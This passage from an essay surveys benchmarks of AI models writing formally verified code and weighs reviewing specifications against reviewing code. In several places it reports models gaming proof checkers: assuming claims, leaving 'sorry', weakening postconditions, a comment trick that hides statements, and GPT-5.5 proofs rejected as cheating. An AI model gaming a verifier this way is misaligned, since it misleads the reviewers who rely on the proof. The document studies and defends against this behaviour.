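A benchmark can supply the statement, the code, both or neither. Xie and colleagues tried several of these combinations on VeriContest, their set of 1,006 programming problems in Verus. Starting from a description in ordinary language, GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct statement for 57.2%. Given both the statement and the code, it found a proof for 13.8%. It got all three right for only 6.8%, its end-to-end rate. That is close to what the separate rates would give if failures at each step were independent:

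$$0.572 \times 0.975 \times 0.138 \approx 0.077.$$

On 200 of the problems, GPT-5.5 found a proof 10.5% of the time in one attempt and 20.5% of the time in ten separate attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 10.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded about $1 - (1 - 0.105)^{10} \approx 67\%$ of the time, so the model was mostly failing on the same problems repeatedly. Showing it Verus's error messages and letting it revise its proof for up to ten rounds raised the success rate to 48.5%.

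Benchmarks also count successes differently. The headline figures in *A benchmark for vericoding* are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved, so no single model reached them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts a software library as solved only if an agent proves every theorem about it.

A test must filter out cheating, or it will count assumed claims as proofs. Xie and colleagues run Verus with its `--no-cheating` option, which rejects `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `assume_specification`. A reviewer can use the same option as a first check, but a program that calls unverified libraries may need some of these features.

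The table also includes three newer sets of results. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real software issues. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried newer models on VeriContest's proof task. Ma and colleagues, whose work on training came up earlier, used the human-written Dafny programs in DafnyBench, with the code and proofs removed.

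| Test | The model receives | Attempts | Filter | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, September 2025 | statement | 5 for most tasks | search for known tricks | Dafny 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1), Verus 30.9% and Lean 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| AlgoVeri, February 2026 | statement and choice of algorithm | up to 15 rounds of repair | a language model reads the solution | Dafny 42.9% (GPT-5.3 Codex), Verus 24.7% (Gemini 3 Flash), Lean 11.7% (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
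| VeriContest, end to end, May 2026 | description | 1 | `--no-cheating`, and checks on the statement | Verus 6.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| VeriContest, proof only, May 2026 | statement and code | 1 | `--no-cheating`, and no edits to either | Verus 13.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| VeriContest, proof only, October 2026 | statement and code | up to 40 official checks, with tools | exact match of the statement, three standard axioms | Lean 100% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
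| Vero, August 2026 | all statements for a library | 90 minutes, with tools | protected text, permitted axioms, a language model | Lean 63% of libraries (GPT-5.5) |
| SWE-Proof, writing the statement, September 2026 | issue and existing code | an agent with a verifier | three language models look for errors | 56% of statements correct (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| SWE-Proof, statement supplied, September 2026 | issue, existing code and statement | an agent with a verifier | hidden tests, and three language models | 94% of issues fixed, with a proof (Claude Opus 4.8) |
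| DafnyBench, October 2026 | statement | 20 turns, with tools | exact match of the statement, search for assumptions | Dafny 97.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

### The 2025 baseline

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. Together, the nine models tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main set of Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. These figures are out of date, but people still quote them as if they described a single current model.

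The researchers also listed ways in which a model could get past the checker:

- assuming `false` or leaving a `sorry`
- changing the postcondition to `true`
- copying an implementation that the specification already contains
- opening a comment in one gap and closing it in a later one, so that the statement in between disappears

They expected the comment trick but never saw a model use it. To make copying harder, they marked many functions in the Dafny and Verus specifications as ghost code, which the verifier can read but the running program can't call.

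In a sample of the successful solutions inspected by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Almost a quarter of the sampled solutions therefore had valid proofs of specifications that did not capture the intended task.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean on the same tasks

The vericoding scores can't be compared fairly across languages, because each language has its own mix of tasks. A better comparison uses the 150 to 190 tasks per language that come from Verina, a set of short Lean exercises. Counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it, the models solved 87% of these in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. The mix of tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, although translation may have made some tasks easier.

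Zhao and colleagues removed that doubt in AlgoVeri by having specialists write matching specifications for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. The tasks range from sorting to red-black trees and maximum flow, and many require a property to hold across a whole data structure, such as every path through a tree having the same number of black nodes. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, for four of the seven models tested. GPT-5.3 Codex had eight rounds of repair and the others had fifteen.

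| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.3 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Six of the seven models did best in Dafny. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain, since two of the models in the table did equally well in both. Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps by itself. Dafny's integers also have no upper limit, so the model doesn't have to prove that a sum fits in 64 bits, which it does have to prove in Verus.

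These scores count only solutions that also passed a language model's review. The review rejected proofs that relied on `sorry` or a contradictory assumption. It also rejected valid proofs about a simpler algorithm than the one the task named. The review halved GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean score from 23.4%. For someone who reviews only the statement, a simpler algorithm is a legitimate answer unless the statement limits the running time, so the most relevant score for them is between the scores before and after this review.

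Lean scores have since risen considerably. By August 2026, Li and colleagues found with P³ that agents with Lean tools solved up to 48% of the same 77 tasks, more than any model in February's tests solved in Dafny with one series of repairs. The rise shows that a low score in one language can reflect the models and tools of the time more than the language. Lean isn't necessarily easier than Dafny now, because the newer agents had better models and up to $30 per task.

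### Results in Rocq

AlgoVeri, VeriContest and Vero don't test models in Rocq, so the evidence for Rocq comes from separate studies with little in common. At the low end, *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each theorem from real projects. Three proved none of the theorems, and the best proved 12%. *RAIN* (2026) reports a substantially higher success rate than earlier Rocq provers, using an agent that gets feedback on the current state of the proof.

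Stronger models have completed much larger tasks with human help. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof for part of a compiler. People guided it and gave it an existing proof as a template, but they didn't write any Rocq proofs themselves. This proof and the much larger xv6 proof described earlier show that models can write long Rocq proofs, but not how often they succeed.

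*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) is the only one of these studies to compare Rocq with another language. An agent had 30 minutes to write and verify an interpreter for 47 instructions of RISC-V, a processor design. It finished in Rocq, with 1,859 lines that Rocq then translated to C++, but ran out of time in Dafny. When a Rocq proof got stuck, the agent could see exactly what remained to be proved, while Dafny's solver sometimes just timed out. AlgoVeri's Dafny and Lean scores would lead one to expect the opposite result, but this comparison covers a single program and doesn't show which language is easier for models.

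### From one prompt to an agent on VeriContest

GPT-5.5 scored 13.8% on VeriContest proofs from a single prompt, without being able to run Verus. The other strong models did about as well, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 13.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 12.9%.

Formal statements also made it harder for the models to write code. GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.5% with the ordinary description to 77.4% with only the formal statement, and was 84.5% with both. A common mistake was using Verus's unlimited `int` and `nat` types, which exist only for specifications, in code that has to run. Sending the model the original request along with the statement is therefore sensible, although *A benchmark for vericoding* found no significant benefit from this when models also had to prove their code.

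Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues proved all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the Rust verifier Rust-Prover. The verifier translates the code and its specification into Lean, where each specification becomes one or more theorems, 1,325 in all. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% passed at the first official check. The agents could run Lean as often as they liked between official checks.

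One problem is to reverse the digits of an integer, returning 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The program moves digits one at a time from `cur` to `res`. For 123, the (`cur`, `res`) pairs are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof needs an invariant that links every pair to the final answer. Opus 5.5 found the invariant that both numbers are non-negative and that continuing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same result. It wrote about 150 lines of Lean in about two minutes, and the proof passed on the third official check.

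The proofs are sound, but the statements they prove were translated, and a translation that weakened a statement would make it easier to prove. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. An agent reviewed most of the others and found no errors, but about 140 had neither a complete test nor an individual review. The group also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched those of the Rust originals.

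To separate the effect of the newer model from that of Lean and the tools, the group also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts with feedback. Even without feedback, it did far better on these hard problems than GPT-5.5 had done on the whole set. The known Verus proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, but an invariant learned from a Verus proof could still have helped with a Lean one.

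The result doesn't depend on one model. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also proved all ten at every level of reasoning effort. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved at least eight at every level. For tasks of this size, finding the proof is no longer the main difficulty.

### Whole libraries

Vero is harder because its theorems depend on each other. Ye and colleagues built its 43 Lean projects from real software, with 743 functions and 2,705 theorems. In the main test, the agent must write all the functions and prove all the theorems in 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 completed 27 projects at its extra-high effort setting but only 2 at medium effort. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2.

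At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the theorems and completed 63% of the projects. A project has 63 theorems on average, so if each had an independent 87.3% chance of being proved, the agent would almost never complete an average project ($0.873^{63} \approx 0.0002$). It completed far more because its failures cluster. The unproved theorems in a project typically depend on the same few invariants, which the agent never found.

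Helper lemmas made up most of the proof text in the projects that agents completed, and in all but two of those projects, several theorems shared a lemma. Agents that had to write both the code and the proofs proved about 84% of the theorems that needed no helper lemma, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more. For agents that were given the code, the figures were 80% and 39%. Such chains probably explain why scores drop so sharply as software gets larger.

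Benchmarks based on finished projects can hide this difficulty. VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 proof tasks from Verus projects, and the best agent solved more than 80% of them. *SeVerus* (2026) questions how far this result applies to new software, which lacks the supporting proofs already present in a finished project.

Agents can prove more theorems when they are free to choose the code. In five cases, they replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 theorems for their own versions, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient.

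The grader rejected GPT-5.5's proofs as cheating on 14% of the theorems it didn't prove at extra-high effort. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 usually left their unfinished theorems without a proof. Checks for assumed claims therefore matter most on the last few theorems of a difficult project, where a strong model can't find a valid proof.

### Real issues and missing specifications

SWE-Proof starts with a bug report and a large Python project, which is closer to everyday programming. One report is about Matplotlib, a plotting library, cutting off part of a histogram. The reference specification requires a box that contains every point and touches at least one point on each side. These are the two clauses of `Largest`, applied to both ends of two axes.

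Each proof covers a version of the changed code written for Nagini (a verifier for Python), Velvet (a verifier built on Lean) or Lean itself, rather than the Python patch. The proofs assume how functions that the fix calls but doesn't change will behave. Language models then judge whether the verified version and the patch do the same thing.

Without any specification, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the 500 issues according to the project's hidden tests. Language models then looked for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the human fix, and only 58.2% of the issues still had a passing patch. Some of those differences may be harmless, but the hidden tests clearly missed a lot.

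Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised the share of issues fixed to about 95%. Part of the gain came from showing the agent which functions to change, which alone raised the share to 88.2%. Asking the agent to write and use its own specification made almost no difference, and it fixed between 83.8% and 85.6% of issues.

The reason is that only 56% of the specifications it wrote were correct, according to language models used to look for faults in them. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of the specifications, was leaving out part of the task. For example, an issue might require changes to both the function that saves a setting and the one that loads it, but the specification covers only saving. The loading code could then be wrong even if the clauses about saving are perfect. Only 3.9% of the specifications were too weak about the functions they did cover.

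Proofs did little to expose these gaps. In about 85% of cases, the agent both fixed the issue and proved its code against its own specification. The 56% figure is less certain than the proofs because it relies on language models' judgements, but those judgements did correlate with whether the agent fixed the issue. The specifications failed the check for 92% of the issues that the agent didn't fix and 51% of those it did.

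### Training on the verifier's feedback

Most of these agents use the verifier only while solving a task. Ma and colleagues also used it to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a freely available model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The model makes eight attempts at each task and learns from how each attempt's reward differs from the average. The usual reward is 1 for a program that verifies and 0 otherwise, so if all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

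Their reward gives partial credit instead. Ω is the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that an attempt meets, and each square bracket below equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{score} = \Omega - [\text{statement changed}] - 3\,[\text{claim assumed}] + 2\,[\text{verified honestly}].$$

An honest proof that verifies scores at least 2, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. Changing the statement scores at most 0, and assuming a claim scores at most −2, which is worse than submitting nothing (−1.5). The task fixes the list of obligations, so adding a trivial invariant such as `true` does not raise the score.

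| Training | DafnyBench tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 66.1 |
| imitating human-written proofs | 53.2 |
| reward of 1 or 0 | 71.0 |
| partial credit | 93.5 |

On the held-out part of DafnyBench, the new reward brought the model close to Claude Opus 4.7 (97.6%) and slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.7%). On SWE-Proof tasks with a given Nagini specification, the model's score rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best version of the model using the same tasks they report results on. But they did this for every method in the table, so the large advantage over a reward of 1 or 0 is still convincing.

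Some of the skill carried over to Verus, a language that wasn't in the training. The model trained on Dafny improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of short Verus tasks. In another experiment, the model had to write both a verified Nagini program and a working patch for the Python project. The share of issues it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

When given the code and asked only for the proof, the trained model solved 76.7% of the DafnyBench tasks, compared with 95.4% for Opus 4.7, so its weakness is in writing proofs rather than code. As in Tan's experiment, a trivial program that satisfies a weak contract still earns the full reward.

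### Why similar tests give different scores

The software that connects a model to the checker can change the score as much as a new model would. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 Lean proof tasks from real projects. With the same add-on agent and the same low effort setting, the model solved all 100 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 67 in OpenCode, another coding tool. A failure in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

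Faulty reference specifications can make scores too low or too high. If 10% of a benchmark's specifications are impossible to satisfy, even a perfect model can score at most 90%. If another 10% are so weak that a constant satisfies them, a poor model can earn those points by returning a constant. According to Zhao and colleagues, the company Harmonic found errors in 10% of Verina's specifications. The CLEVER audit described earlier found errors in half of that benchmark's specifications. After the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the best agent completed 96% of the rest.

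Proof automation accounts for much of Dafny's early lead, but it matters less when an agent can keep working on a proof until it passes. Task size and having to write the theorem statement remain bigger obstacles. Someone with a short function and a finished statement can expect results like those of October 2026 on VeriContest, but the results on Vero are a better guide for a whole verified library.

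### What a failed attempt costs

When the checker rejects a proof, the user loses the money and time spent on the attempt but doesn't end up with a wrong program, so it is reasonable to try a cheap model first. Suppose an attempt with the cheap model costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a stronger model that always succeeds costs $C$. Trying the cheap model first costs $c + (1-p)C$ on average, which is less than $C$ whenever $c < pC$.

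Serbanuta and colleagues tried this on all 1,325 theorems. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, proved 1,146 of them (86%), and Opus 5.5 proved the rest. An Opus proof cost $1.35 on average, so trying Luna first saved money if it cost less than about $1.17 per theorem attempted. In an earlier test, Luna had cost around 20 cents per theorem proved. The recorded total cost fell from $1,792 to $643, although some Luna sessions have no cost record. The median time per proof rose from 3 minutes to 32.

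Repeated attempts are safe only if the checks and the theorem statement are sound, because each attempt gives the model another chance to find a gap in the checks or a trivial program that satisfies a weak statement.

The user also can't tell from a rejection whether the program is wrong, the statement is impossible, or the model stopped too soon. In one experiment, Haiku 5.5 gave up on ten theorems at low effort within about two minutes each, at a total cost of $0.15. It proved all ten at its two highest effort settings.

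Vero lets an agent show that a statement is impossible by submitting a proof that no program satisfies a theorem, or that several theorems contradict each other. Lean checks that proof like any other. A reviewer can let the model answer the same way. If the `listMax` task lacked the precondition that the list is not empty, the model could prove `¬ ∃ m, Spec [] m`, meaning that no number is a correct answer for the empty list. The reviewer would then know to correct the statement instead of paying for more attempts.

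When an agent writes a library, it may prove most of the theorems but not all. The proved theorems are still valid, but Ye and colleagues point out that an unproved one may be false for the agent's code, so the behavior it describes still needs ordinary testing and review.

Errors in the statement do more harm because the checker doesn't reject them. When GPT-5.5 wrote the statements for VeriContest, 43% were wrong. If the user misses such an error, the finished software can have a bug even though everyone believes it is verified.

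## Is the statement less work to read than the code?

Reviewing only the statement is worthwhile if it takes less work, or catches more, than reviewing the code. Two essays make the general case for the practice. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, from February 2026, argues that proof is becoming practical on a large scale. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

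1. AI is making proofs cheap.
2. A proof checker rejects bad proofs, so it doesn't matter that a model wrote them.
3. A statement is easier to produce than a proof or a fast program.
4. People should therefore concentrate on the statement and leave the code and proof to machines.

Kleppmann compares the unread code to the machine code that a compiler produces, which programmers don't bother to look at.

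### Testing the argument

Proofs used to take a lot of work. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers spent 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of C correct, or about half a person-day per line. Claude Opus 5.5's median proof on VeriContest cost $1.20, so the first premise now holds for short programs. Large systems remain harder, partly because proofs grow faster than statements. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, studied six verification projects, four of them parts of seL4. Within each project, proof length grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions in the statement, not counting definitions the proof never used, so doubling the definitions meant about four times as much proof.

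The second premise holds if the reviewer takes the precautions described earlier against assumed claims, altered statements and bugs in the checker.

The third premise is about writing a specification, which Kleppmann argues is much quicker than writing a proof and de Moura argues is easier than writing optimized code. Both claims are plausible, but a reviewer needs to know whether the statement is easier to *read* than the code, and neither essay gives evidence about that.

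The conclusion also assumes that people review code only to find out whether it does the right thing. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) surveyed 50 people, and the risks of AI-assisted development they chose most often concerned code quality and long-term maintainability. A correctness proof addresses neither, although both matter less if models do all the maintenance and prove every new version. One developer in the study estimated that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it, which helps explain why people want a shortcut.

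### How long statements are

A fair count of the lines to read includes every definition a reader has to open. The Dafny contract of `Largest` is four lines long, including its signature. The code is five lines long, not counting brackets and invariants, so the statement is only one line shorter.

According to Ma and colleagues, the median specification in the DafnyBench benchmark, which contains textbook algorithms and small libraries, has 16 lines, with one precondition and two postconditions. In the SWE-Proof benchmark, it has 117 lines, with four preconditions and eight postconditions. The SWE-Proof specifications also refer to project-specific concepts and often cover several interacting functions, so each line is probably harder to understand.

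The real code changes behind SWE-Proof affect an average of 14 lines in two functions. A reviewer would read about eight times as many lines of specification as of changed code. This ratio exaggerates the difference in work, because reviewers usually have to read some of the surrounding code to understand a change. Even so, a typical bug fix is probably quicker to review as code.

For a large system, the best figures come from the seL4 kernel. When its developers completed their first proof in 2009, the specification of the kernel's behaviour was about 4,900 lines in the language of Isabelle, the proof assistant they used, compared with 8,700 lines of C. Line counts in different languages aren't quite comparable, and the C code takes up 15,000 lines when translated into Isabelle. The proof was 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.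 Skipping the proof saves a lot of reading, but only for a reviewer who would otherwise have read it. Someone who would otherwise have reviewed the C saves between 44% and two thirds of the reading, depending on which count of the C is fairer.

Statements like this one get longer as programs grow. Klein and colleagues compared the specification and code of each seL4 system call and found that their lengths rose in proportion. They address this by proving shorter properties of the specification, such as integrity, which means that nothing can change data without permission. The C code does only what the specification allows, so it has this property too, and a reviewer could read the definition of integrity and skip most of the 4,900 lines. However, integrity covers much less than the full specification, since even a kernel that refused every request would have it.

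A short statement can also depend on a large library. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that three mathematicians defined a perfectoid space, an object from modern geometry, in Lean. Their definition combines more than 3,000 others. A reader can stop at definitions that many people already use and have checked, but a new software project has few of those.

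### Reading time for seL4

Suppose a reviewer reads C and assembly at 300 lines an hour, and each line of specification takes $r$ times as long as a line of code. In 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof left out the assembly and the 1,200 lines of C that start the system, so someone relying on the proof should still read those 1,800 lines. The two kinds of review take

$$\text{code only: } \frac{9300}{300} = 31 \text{ hours}, \qquad \text{statement and unproved code: } \frac{4900\,r + 1800}{300} \text{ hours}.$$

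| Time per line of specification | Statement and unproved code |
|---|---|
| same as code ($r = 1$) | 22 hours |
| half as long again ($r = 1.5$) | 31 hours |
| twice as long ($r = 2$) | 39 hours |

The speed of 300 lines an hour is a guess, but it doesn't affect the break-even point, which is just above $r = 1.5$. The comparison also understates the value of reviewing the statement, because a person who spends 31 hours reading C will miss some bugs, while the proof rules out every departure from the specification in the 7,500 lines it covers. Reviewing the statement could therefore be the better use of time even if it took slightly longer.

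There is little evidence about $r$. The most relevant experiment is in Snook's *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* (2001). Snook gave 18 students a specification of road traffic in Z, a formal notation, and another 18 a Java program with the same structure. The students then described what they had read. The average score was 6% lower for Z, a difference that chance could easily explain, and both groups worked at about the same rate. With so few students, Snook could be 95% confident only that the average Z score would be at least 75% of the Java score.

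This suggests that formal notation isn't in itself much harder to read than code. But the specification deliberately mirrored the program, whereas a useful statement usually leaves out how the program works. The students also didn't have to find any errors. Presentation may matter too. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues found that 41 students understood a formal specification faster when it included diagrams. *AfterVibe* (2026) proposes that people mainly review specifications, but leaves the question of whether this will work to future research.

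### Where a short statement covers a lot

The extreme case comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The Lean proof is about 17 million lines long, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. The statement fits in one sentence of ordinary language: every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

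People had written the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib, along with the theory of the zeta function and a proof of a classic theorem about prime numbers. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have caused trouble in that work. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement.

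Some software comes close to this. lean-zip's round-trip law stays the same length however complicated the compressor becomes. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, a conservation law and its proof still applied after the program gained scheduled operations and the generated code grew substantially. Nobody proved that code correct, so the study is better evidence that such laws are stable than that the program satisfied them.

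Equivalence to a reference program is also easy to review if, as de Moura suggests, the reference is slow but obviously correct. For `listMax`, the short recursive version could be the reference, and the version that keeps a running maximum could be the program that runs. This would save little reading for a five-line function but could save a lot for a heavily optimized program. It also suits reviewers who can read code but not logical formulas.

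### Where the code is already the shortest description

Business rules are often a list of cases with no simpler principle behind them. Suppose a shop ships orders of $50 or more free and charges $3 to members and $6 to everyone else:

```dafny
method ShippingFee(total: nat, member: bool) returns (fee: nat)
  ensures fee == if total >= 50 then 0 else if member then 3 else 6
{
  fee := if total >= 50 then 0 else if member then 3 else 6;
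}
```

The statement and the code are the same line, so the proof saves the reviewer no reading. A general law, such as "members never pay more than other customers", can still help, but the reviewer can't use it to determine whether the fee should be $3.

Other software has no agreed description. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* observes that formal verification has succeeded with compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which have clear boundaries and stable purposes, unlike web browsers and word processors. Users' requirements for an application with a large interface are often a collection of stories about how they will use it, which are hard to express formally.

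Even the PDF file format has been hard to specify formally, though it has a public standard and many working programs. Those programs repair faulty files in different ways so that users can open them. Galois, a research company that specializes in formal methods, spent several years on a formal specification that neither matched real PDF readers nor settled what they should do. In a large collection of PDF files, the researchers couldn't classify most as good or bad. A model that writes proofs easily doesn't help with this, because people first have to agree on what counts as a valid file.

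A contract's precondition and postcondition can't express some code changes. When Ma and colleagues extended SWE-Proof's method to a second set of 266 tasks, 22 failed in all three verification systems for this reason. Most of those 22 changes only renamed or moved code.

### One generator for 1,276 translations

Normally, every new program needs its own statement. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, tries to avoid this for translation from Rocq to Lean. A person reviews a tool called rocq-dove once, and the tool then generates a correctness statement for each translation:

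1. rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. A model writes the Lean translation.
3. An existing importer converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in one language.
4. The model proves in Rocq that the original and the converted version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks the proof, its statement and its assumptions.

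Defining "equivalent" was difficult. Two data types are equivalent if converting any value of either type to the other and back returns the original value. This test is far too weak for logical claims, because any two true claims pass it. A translation could replace a theorem that a compiler is correct with `True` and still pass. The researchers therefore also required the parts of each claim to correspond. A mistake in this definition could have made all the generated statements too weak, so the single review must be very careful.

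The team applied rocq-dove to all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on Rocq. Models translated 1,237 of them (97%) and proved the translations correct without human help. The rest were blocked by six difficult statements, which people solved in about 15 hours, and models then finished the other 33. The source was about 6,000 lines long, the Lean translation 25,000 and the proofs 215,000. Theorem Labs estimates that the work would have taken people 2.75 person-years. It describes the human oversight as $O(1)$, meaning it stays constant however many programs the models translate.

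That claim is reasonable for reviewing the definition of a correct translation, but it has several limits:

- The theorem establishes only that the translation matches its source. If nobody has reviewed the source, somebody still has to, and that work grows with its length.
- The method needs an existing program to compare with. Theorem Labs argues that many new features are largely transformations of old ones, but the experiment tested only translation.
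- The 15 hours went on the six hard statements. They don't include designing and reviewing rocq-dove.
- The textbook was probably in the models' training data, and most of its statements are short. The share that the team rated easy for the models fell from 93% for the shortest statements to 13% at 17 to 19 lines, and none were easy at 20 lines or more.
- The result depends on the importer and on an extra axiom that bridges a difference between the two logics.

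lf-lean is therefore good evidence that one review can cover many translations, optimizations or other rewrites of trusted code. It says little about new software.

### Changing requirements, few readers and drafts by models

*Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the cost of writing and maintaining formal specifications as a main reason industry rarely uses them. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* points out that requirements, implementations and verification tools all change. People may not update their specifications to match. In the student projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, students or their AI agents edited only 12% of the specifications after work on the code had started.

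Those specifications were in ordinary language, so nothing forced anyone to update them. With a proof, a code change that violates the statement fails the check, and someone has to correct the code or the statement. A reviewer can then read only the altered clauses and whatever depends on them. General laws also need fewer updates than detailed contracts. However, code can still gain or change behaviour that the statement doesn't cover without making any proof fail.

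Another objection is that few engineers can read a formal statement. Kleppmann concedes that it takes expertise. De Moura answers that AI can explain specifications in plain language, and notes more than 200,000 people have installed Lean, though installing it doesn't show that they can judge a specification. Snook also interviewed experienced users of formal methods at five companies, who thought typical engineers could read formal specifications and that the difficulty was in writing them. The interviewees had already chosen to use the methods, so they may have been optimistic.

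Learning the notation is probably a smaller problem than noticing errors in the statement. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment missed about half of the incorrect postconditions even in Python, a language they knew.

If a model also drafts the statement, the reviewer still has to check a model's work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) accepts that AI moves human effort from writing specifications to reviewing them. The students in *Is This Code Mine?* were supposed to provide the specifications, but in most projects the agent wrote those too. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were placeholders that nobody filled in.

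The best argument for reviewing the statement instead of the code is that a short statement is easier to check than a long program, and the reviewer can test it on right and wrong answers before any code exists. This argument holds for a compression law, but it is much less convincing for a 117-line specification of a 14-line change, especially since just over half of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for SWE-Proof were correct.

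Keeping the original request short helps in both cases. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends at most 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, for a specification in ordinary language. In the banking case study, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole sections of specifications longer than a few pages. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* also suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models separately and comparing the programs they write. If the programs behave differently, the request was ambiguous, and its author should clarify it before anyone turns it into a formal statement.
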